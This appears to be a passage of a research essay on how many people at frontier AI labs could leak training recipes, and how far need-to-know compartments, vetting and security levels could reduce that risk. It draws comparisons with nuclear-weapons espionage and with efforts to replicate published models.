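If training a model is like this, a researcher who changes labs would help a rival far more than the documents she could have copied. But Collins also found that a phone call was sometimes what a struggling laboratory needed, so conversations are a risk too. A rival with stolen files would be much better off if it also had a friendly former colleague to answer questions.

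### Copying the atomic bomb

Countries that wanted nuclear weapons had far more money and stronger motives than Collins's physicists, but they had similar problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of the bomb and on designers' recollections. They concluded that if a generation of designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons later would have to partly reinvent them.

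The founders of Los Alamos expected to design the bomb fairly easily once they had the plutonium or uranium. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Jobs that had looked routine, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles, turned out to require research.

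Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs's description. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper article about their research, that this still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. But Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and its design was significantly different.

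A rival with complete files could still fail. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two test bombs fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes this partly to the designers' lack of experience. They were also testing new designs and materials, so they might have succeeded if they had simply copied an existing bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages.

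### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began an experiment to find out whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. It assigned two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published records of the project, managers isolated the three from the rest of the laboratory. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give them a clue through a facial expression.

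After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design for a plutonium implosion bomb, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told Dobson that it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. But according to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers wrote that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' results, and nobody built the bomb to test the design.

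The experiment shows how much a capable team can work out without a leak, but the physicists had several advantages. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of those with American doctorates. They also only had to design the bomb. To build it, their imaginary country would have needed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, and several hundred people to run them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence mainly concerns the skills needed to make a bomb that works, which the experiment barely tested.

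### How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union

Historians can only estimate how much the spies sped up the Soviet bomb. David Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Ord reports that estimates often fall between one and two years, and that the historian Richard Rhodes prefers two. A saving of one to two years would mean that espionage cut the wait between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test from five or six years to four, or by a fifth to a third.

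In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) finds it hard to estimate how much spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project, because Soviet scientists didn't entirely trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Most of the effort went into making plutonium and enriched uranium, which they also had to work out mostly on their own. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists who could use the intelligence and could have continued more slowly without it. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. He also reports the project leader's view that 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Soviet scientists found in Germany, saved a year in building their first reactor. That find may have helped the project as much as a good deal of the spying did.

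The Soviet Union also received far more than one leak. Ord cites an estimate that its spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages over several years. Yet the most valuable secret may have been short enough to state in one sentence. Rhodes bases his estimate of two years mainly on the fact that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which the Soviets learned in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned in August 1945.

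A leak helps a rival only if the rival believes it. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but Holloway says nobody acted on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. An AI lab could check a stolen training technique much more easily, because it can often try one on a small model within days.

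### What a written training recipe leaves out

Some of these obstacles are weaker in AI. A model's developers do most of their work on computers, so their code contains many of the details that a laser builder would have to learn by watching. But a whole pipeline can run to the tens of thousands of lines that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines would come to 2 megabytes, or 2,000 times Dean's kilobyte. That is too much for an employee to pass on in conversation, but it is still a millionth of the size of the weights and would take a moment to copy onto a memory stick.

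A rival that obtained the code would also have to rewrite parts of it, because the lab's engineers wrote it for their own chips, network and datasets. Settings that kept training stable on the lab's system might fail on the rival's. When something went wrong, the rival would need to know why the engineers had chosen a particular setting, and they may never have written the reason down.

Attempts to reproduce published models show how much work can remain after a rival has the recipe. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its learning rate and the proportions of its training data. Two years later Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size that roughly matched GPT-3 on many tests. During training, hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier copy of the model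 and lowered the learning rate. Their published logbook is more than 100 pages long.

DeepSeek's reasoning method is a closer comparison, because other labs tried it as soon as R1 came out. *DAPO*, a March 2025 paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes one such attempt. The researchers started from the same Qwen model that DeepSeek used in one of its experiments. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on a hard American mathematics contest, but the researchers' first attempt, with the published formula, scored only 30%.

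After several changes, the team reached 50%. The largest gain came from leaving out problems where the model's answers were all correct or all wrong, because under DeepSeek's formula the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers get the same score.

The published formula was therefore not enough to repeat DeepSeek's result. But someone who knew the missing parts could have explained them in an hour, and a skilled team found its own solutions within two months of DeepSeek's paper. Tacit knowledge seems to have delayed this rival by weeks, compared with years for Western physicists working on sapphire.

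That protection probably weakens with time. According to Dennis, the first laboratories to use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each depended on a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories can now buy a machine that does the work. AI developers make training easier in the same way when they release working code, as the *DAPO* team did. AI agents may speed this up by helping a rival find faults that once only an experienced engineer would have recognised.

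### Chips, data and engineers

A complete recipe is of little use to a rival that can't afford to follow it. DeepSeek estimated that the computing power for V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Someone who stole V3's recipe could have skipped many trial runs, but would still have needed thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of suitable data and engineers who could keep the system running. The data can be especially hard to replace if the lab licensed it or paid experts to write it.

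Most thieves can't meet these requirements, but the ones labs have most reason to fear can. Other frontier developers already have the chips and staff, and a state can supply them to a company it favours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without these resources could sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use part of it to close a particular gap. CXMT needed seven years to turn Samsung's process steps into mass production. A leading AI lab with similar notes could start using them almost at once, because it already has the equivalent of a factory.

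Strong rivals are also the most likely to discover a technique themselves. A small hint is most useful to a lab that has nearly solved the problem, but it may save that lab only a few weeks. A weaker developer has more to learn from a leak but is less able to use it.

### A recipe that changes every month

A leak gives a rival the recipe as it was on a particular day. Dean's definition of useful secrets covers only the past 30 days, so the important 10 kilobytes are different each month. Over a year they would add up to 120 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words. A rival that stole one kilobyte in January would have less than 1% of that total.

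Past progress gives a rough idea of how quickly a stolen recipe loses value. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If a lab improved at that rate while a rival kept using the stolen recipe, the rival would need 1.7 times as much computing power as the lab to match its performance after six months, 2.8 times after a year and 8 times after two years. The gap would usually be smaller, because the rival would make its own improvements and learn from published research.

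A rival would have to steal repeatedly to keep up by theft. An intruder who kept access to a lab's code repository could see each change as engineers made it, and perhaps the experiments they abandoned. A spy who remained on the staff could provide something similar, and most of the recent American spies in Herbig's study lasted at least a year.

Lawful job moves can have a similar effect. Each year, 37 or so people with working knowledge of the recipe might leave Anthropic. If a third of them joined the same competitor, it would gain about one well-informed recruit a month. Each recruit could tell the competitor what had happened at Anthropic since the previous one left.

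### What different leaks give away

A rival that wants a whole recipe from people's memories needs to hear from many of them. Suppose the recipe has *k* techniques and each informant knows one, chosen at random. To learn *m* different techniques, the rival needs on average this many informants:

*k*/*k* + *k*/(*k* − 1) + … + *k*/(*k* − *m* + 1)

If a recipe has 20 techniques and each informant knows one, a rival that picks informants at random needs about 13 to learn half the techniques but about 72 to learn them all, because later informants mostly repeat what it has already heard. If the rival knew whom to approach, 20 would be enough, or fewer if some knew several techniques.

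The leaks that the formula counts therefore do less damage than they first appear to. One person who leaks from memory gives a rival little of the recipe, but she gives away much more if she copies the files or stays in contact with the rival.

| Source of the leak | What a capable rival can gain | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| One talkative person | News that a method works, a warning about failed approaches, or a few compact techniques | Most of the recipe, and the details that make its parts work together |
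| One person who copies the files once | The code and settings for much of the recipe on that date | The reasons behind many choices, and all later improvements |
| A team that changes employer | Many techniques, and the skill to rebuild and adapt them | The old lab's datasets, and whatever it discovers after they leave |
| A spy or intruder with continuing access | The current recipe, with corrections and failed experiments as they happen | Some tacit knowledge, and any chips, data and engineers it does not already have |

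## How far need-to-know rules could cut the number

A spy with continuing access can hand over the whole current recipe only if the lab lets one person see all of it. Under a need-to-know rule, each employee sees only what her task requires. The lab applies the rule by dividing its secrets into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the main way to protect algorithmic insights. They say compartments should limit what an adversary gains from any single breach and reduce the number of people who know everything. How far a lab could reduce that number depends on how many employees must see several compartments to do their jobs.

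### What compartments change

Suppose 1,100 people, the rough estimate for Anthropic, have access to all 20 techniques in a recipe. That makes 22,000 pairs of a person and a technique they can access. If access to each technique were limited to 40 people, there would be only 800 pairs, a cut of 96%. The number of people who know something valuable would fall much less, from 1,100 to 800, if nobody had access to two techniques, but each person could then give away only one of the 20.

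A lab could also put the same 40 people on every list, so that nobody else knows any of the techniques. If 0.5% of employees are compromised, as Dean assumes at the start of his forecast, a list of 40 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The lab would therefore lose an average of 3.6 of its 20 techniques, whether it uses one shared list or separate ones. With a shared list, it has an 18% chance of losing all 20 and otherwise loses none. With separate lists, it has a 98% chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing more than half.

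A single small group would have suited Ultra, because one disclosure could have ruined it. Separate lists are better for a recipe whose parts depend on each other, since a rival who learns four of the twenty techniques still lacks the other sixteen. Either arrangement is far better than open access. If 1,100 people can read everything, the chance that at least one is compromised is over 99%, and any of them could pass on the entire recipe.

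Compartments also affect who counts as a privileged-access employee, which Dean defines as someone with access to more than 10% of the most useful recent information. If a lab divided that information into 20 equal compartments, someone in one or two of them would see at most 10% and would not count. The lab could reduce the count by hundreds this way without dismissing anyone, although each person no longer counted would still know something worth stealing.

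### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, each matched to a stronger adversary than the last. They illustrate every level with Dr Chen, a data researcher at their imaginary lab, who asks how the efficiency of another team's training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. The lab keeps no record of who has read it, so it can't find out later how many copies exist.

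| Level | Adversary it should usually stop | Who can see the full recipe | What one compromised person outside the training team could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | None | Dozens of people in the channel | The full recipe |
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Any employee who can log in | The full recipe, and other teams' insights |
| 2 | A professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks | The training team, and others with an explicit need | Her own team's material and a summary of the answer |
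| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or a malicious insider | Members of the training compartment | Her own compartment's material and a summary that omits the methods |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with up to $10 million and a year | Members of the training compartment, with two needed for the most sensitive parts | The same, in a copy that the lab can trace to her |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with up to $1 billion and several years | Members of the training compartment, inside a secure building | The same, but she doesn't know who holds the recipe |

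At level 1, the lab has good ordinary security, with encrypted messages, managed laptops and two-step logins. Chen can still read the recipe in the other team's repository, and so can everyone else on the staff. At a company of Anthropic's size, that would be about 5,300 people.

At level 2, she has no access to that repository. She asks her manager, who asks the leader of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This depends largely on managers' judgement, but it cuts access from the whole company to one team and a few others. That is the largest cut of any level, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to impose little burden.

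The higher levels remove few people from the list, but they make it much harder for anyone not on it to get the information. At level 3, the two teams become compartments with the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT, and their members sign separate confidentiality agreements. When a member of ALPINE sends Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, monitoring software records the transfer and raises an alert, because nothing has passed between these compartments before. A spy who kept asking other teams for information would leave a trail of such alerts.

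At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files. Two members of ALPINE must approve Chen's request. Her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and the computer restricts any document she bases on it.

At level 5, each compartment has its own shielded building, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. An administrator who can't see technical material passes on Chen's request. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and it is moved on a storage device that two people control. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone new, or break into another building, for each compartment it wanted.

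This example covers leaks through Chen, but a compromised member of ALPINE could give away the recipe at any level. Encryption can stop someone from copying a file but not from remembering what it contains. Level 5 tries to limit this risk by banning remote work, restricting travel and possibly housing staff on site. The summary itself may also be valuable. If it tells Chen that the recipe works best with twice as much code, a rival might want that sentence more than anything else in SUMMIT's files, and Chen can't do her job without it.

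The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that labs need sophisticated compartments. They also agreed that people inside the lab, and spies who befriend or recruit them, are among the main risks, and they largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. They disagreed about expensive physical protection such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted it was worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought it essential against foreign states.

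Measures that would slow research were also controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so their agreement about compartments is better evidence that compartments improve security than that researchers could work well inside them.

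### The people a lab can't cut

Even a lab with strict need-to-know rules needs some people with access across compartments. The first range below is the earlier estimate of how many people at Anthropic have command of the whole recipe. The others are rough guesses for a company of Anthropic's size.

| Role | What the lab could still withhold | People |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the parts into a final recipe | Very little | 5–50 |
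| Finding faults in large training runs | Plans for later models, and most failed experiments | 20–50 |
| Running the computers and storage | The contents of encrypted files | 10–30 |
| Deciding what to build | Most settings and code | 5–20 |
| Total, if nobody has two roles | | 40–150 |

The people who combine the parts need to know why each team made its choices, because a change to the data may require a different learning rate or a different order of steps. The engineers who diagnose faults need a similarly wide view. The first sign of trouble in a large training run is often a sudden rise in the model's errors, which may come from a corrupt batch of data, an unsuitable setting or a faulty chip. An engineer who could see only the settings might lower the learning rate and never discover the bad data. Runs last for weeks or months, so the lab needs enough of these engineers to cover nights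 and weekends.

The other two groups, administrators and executives, need to know less. Administrators can often read every file on the systems they maintain. Separate encryption keys would prevent them from reading the contents, but somebody would still have to manage the keys. Executives usually don't need the code, but they do need to know what an approach costs and how well it works, including the main ideas, which a rival would want to know.

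These people are in addition to the specialists who work on each technique. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness puts the number of specialists at dozens for each breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more doubtful about dividing researchers this way, and warn that level 5's ban on belonging to two top compartments would particularly hamper AI research, because researchers often have to combine insights from several fields.

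Aschenbrenner's estimate is reasonable for a finished technique, but the work of finding the next one is harder to divide up. A summary was enough for Dr Chen because she already knew that the recipe's efficiency depended on the data, so she knew what to ask. Researchers often discover such connections unexpectedly. For example, a team that tried Qwen's reinforcement-learning method on Llama without access to the mid-training data might have abandoned a good method and never suspected that the data was why it worked poorly.

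A need-to-know rule works only if someone can tell in advance who needs to know, and in research that is often impossible. Groves accepted a version of this argument when he let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely. Unlike Los Alamos, an AI lab can test many combinations of techniques automatically, but someone still has to choose the combinations and interpret the results.

A lab that wanted to keep making discoveries might therefore need about 100 people with a broad view of the recipe and several hundred specialists who each know one or two techniques. That would cut the number with broad access roughly tenfold from the 1,100 people at Anthropic who can probably open large parts of the recipe today. The number who know something worth stealing might hardly fall, because only about 350 people now have working knowledge of an important technique.

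The lab would also have to keep the lists from growing again, as Stellar Wind's did despite regular reviews. Each addition probably seemed reasonable, as it would at a lab when one more engineer could help save an expensive training run.

Strict need-to-know rules would slow research. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a 10% slowdown could hurt a lab if its competitors did not accept it too, but that the country would gain if every lab did. Anthropic has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to test how much productivity would fall, but its Frontier Safety Roadmap gives no figure.

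### Dean's forecast of 200 people, then 100

Dean expected the leading American company to cut the number of employees with privileged access from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and then to about 100 by the end of that year. In his scenario, China steals the company's most advanced model early in 2027, and the American government steps in to help with security. The company reduces the number by firing some employees and cutting off others from information they used to see.

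The forecast relies on AI doing much of the research by then. If AI agents can propose experiments, run them and combine the results, a company can shut out most of its researchers and still make progress. Otherwise, shutting them out would slow it down a good deal. A list of 200 might be possible today under Dean's definition, which doesn't count specialists who stay within one small compartment. But researchers would then miss many of the connections they now find by seeing each other's work.

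Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. That would fit the forecast's timing, though it is one company's expectation about its own technology. Even then, an agent that combines results from every compartment would need access to all of them, so anyone free to give it instructions might be able to ask it for the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security staff at frontier companies already worry about internal AI tools showing people material they aren't permitted to see.

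### Spies in a smaller group

The table applies Dean's starting share of compromised employees (0.5%) and his expected peak (1%) to a company that keeps shortening its list. It assumes that employees become spies independently of each other.

| People with privileged access | Expected spies at 0.5% | Chance of no spies at 0.5% | Chance of no spies at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | About 0.004% | Practically zero |
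| 200 | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 78% | 61% |

Early cuts barely raise the chance of having no spies. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, going from 2,000 people to 1,000 lowers the expected number of spies from ten to five, but the chance that at least one remains is still over 99%. The company would have to cut the number to 138 people for an even chance of having no spies, and to 21 for a 90% chance. Few labs could train a frontier model with only 21 people who know the recipe, unless AI did nearly all the work.

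Reducing the number of people who know the recipe can still help in larger groups, because ten spies can usually give away more than five. Compartments also help by limiting what each spy can see. A lab with 800 specialists in 20 separate compartments will almost certainly have a spy at these rates, but it may still keep most of its recipe secret. The chance of having no spies matters most when one person can see the whole recipe.

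Dean thinks the 200 would probably include at least one spy or coerced employee, which fits the 63% chance at a rate of 0.5%. He predicts that this person would lose access when the company cut the list to 100. If the company removed people at random, the chance would be only one half. It could do better if it had some idea of whom to suspect, but it might be especially reluctant to remove a spy who was also a valued employee.

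All this assumes that the share of spies stays the same as the group shrinks, but it may well rise. A foreign service that once spread its efforts over 2,000 people could concentrate on 50, learning about their debts, relatives and political views. Suppose it can recruit one person on average, however many the lab authorises. The share compromised would then be 0.5% in a group of 200 and 2% in a group of 50, and the chance that the group contains no spies would stay at about 37%. Dean partly allows for this by expecting the share of compromised employees to stay roughly constant after 2026, as heavier recruitment and tighter security cancel each other out.

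A smaller group also contains fewer people who might be open to an approach, and colleagues who know each other well are more likely to notice odd behaviour. A lab can make the group's members harder to find, too. At level 5, even Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, although a foreign service could probably guess some names from old papers and conference talks.

A short list also doesn't stop people who aren't on it, such as the TSMC engineer who used a colleague's password. A lab that cut its authorised group to 50 but left the recipe in an ordinary chat channel would gain very little.

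### What vetting adds

Vetting lowers the share of spies, and halving that share has the same effect as halving the group. If each of 200 people had a 0.25% chance of being a spy, the chance of no spies would be 61%, the same as for 100 people at the original rate of 0.5%.

Screening employees and limiting how many know the recipe work best together. Suppose screening catches 80% of compromised employees but wrongly rejects 5% of loyal ones. In a group of 200, screening would raise the chance of having no spies from 37% to 82%, and the lab would lose about ten loyal people. In a group of 2,000, the chance would reach only 14%, and the lab would lose about 100 loyal people. A lab could also investigate 200 people far more thoroughly than 2,000.

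At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add screening for new hires and software that looks for unusual behaviour. At level 4, employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and be searched when leaving secure areas. They must also take holidays and rotate duties, so that someone else may notice irregularities while they are away. This could expose a spy, but it also requires a second person to learn the work.

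At level 5, the most sensitive insights are open only to people with government security clearances or the equivalent. If a lab limited access to cleared Americans, it would lose researchers from abroad, some of whom might be very hard to replace. Clearances are also far from a guarantee against spying. Most of the spies in Herbig's study held one when they began. Investigators may have kept out many other potential spies, but they can't predict everyone who will start spying years after joining.

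### The delay before restrictions take effect

Some labs already compartmentalize their work. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person complained that "You either had everything or nothing", and the company later refined the approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a wider rule that staff may open only projects they are specifically cleared for, but employees' accounts in AsiaOne of the shared code repository suggest that the rule has not covered everything. Constantin reports that OpenAI also separates parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that Meta keeps other employees out of its superintelligence building. Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its safety roadmap,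 partly to protect intellectual property, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 2026) reports that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 of RAND's framework.

The stricter levels take a long time to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the secure buildings required at level 5 can take years to construct and approve, and advise labs to start well before they need them. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built its prototype and begun using some of the necessary controls, but had prioritised other work over physical security.

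Even if a lab could impose compartments overnight, employees would still know the techniques they had already seen. Suppose each technique stays valuable for a year, the lab replaces techniques at a steady rate, and strict compartments apply only to new ones. After six months, half of the valuable techniques would still be ones the old, larger group had seen, and the last of these would lose their value after a year. If techniques stay valuable for two years instead, that share would be three-quarters after six months and half after a year. A lab that also needed a year to build its controls would get the full benefit three years after it started building them.

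Dean's definition leaves out most of this delay because it counts only access to information from the past 30 days. If the company closes an employee's account today, she will drop out of the count within a month, even if she still remembers the data mixture and the reasons behind it. His forecast of 200 people therefore covers only those who can see new secrets, and far more people could reveal old ones in the first months after such a cut.

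If a lab cut its list from 2,000 people to 200 entirely by firing, 1,800 people would enter the job market with knowledge of its recent methods. In California they could start work for a competitor straight away, and some would resent the lab. It would be safer to keep most of them on other projects until their knowledge was out of date.
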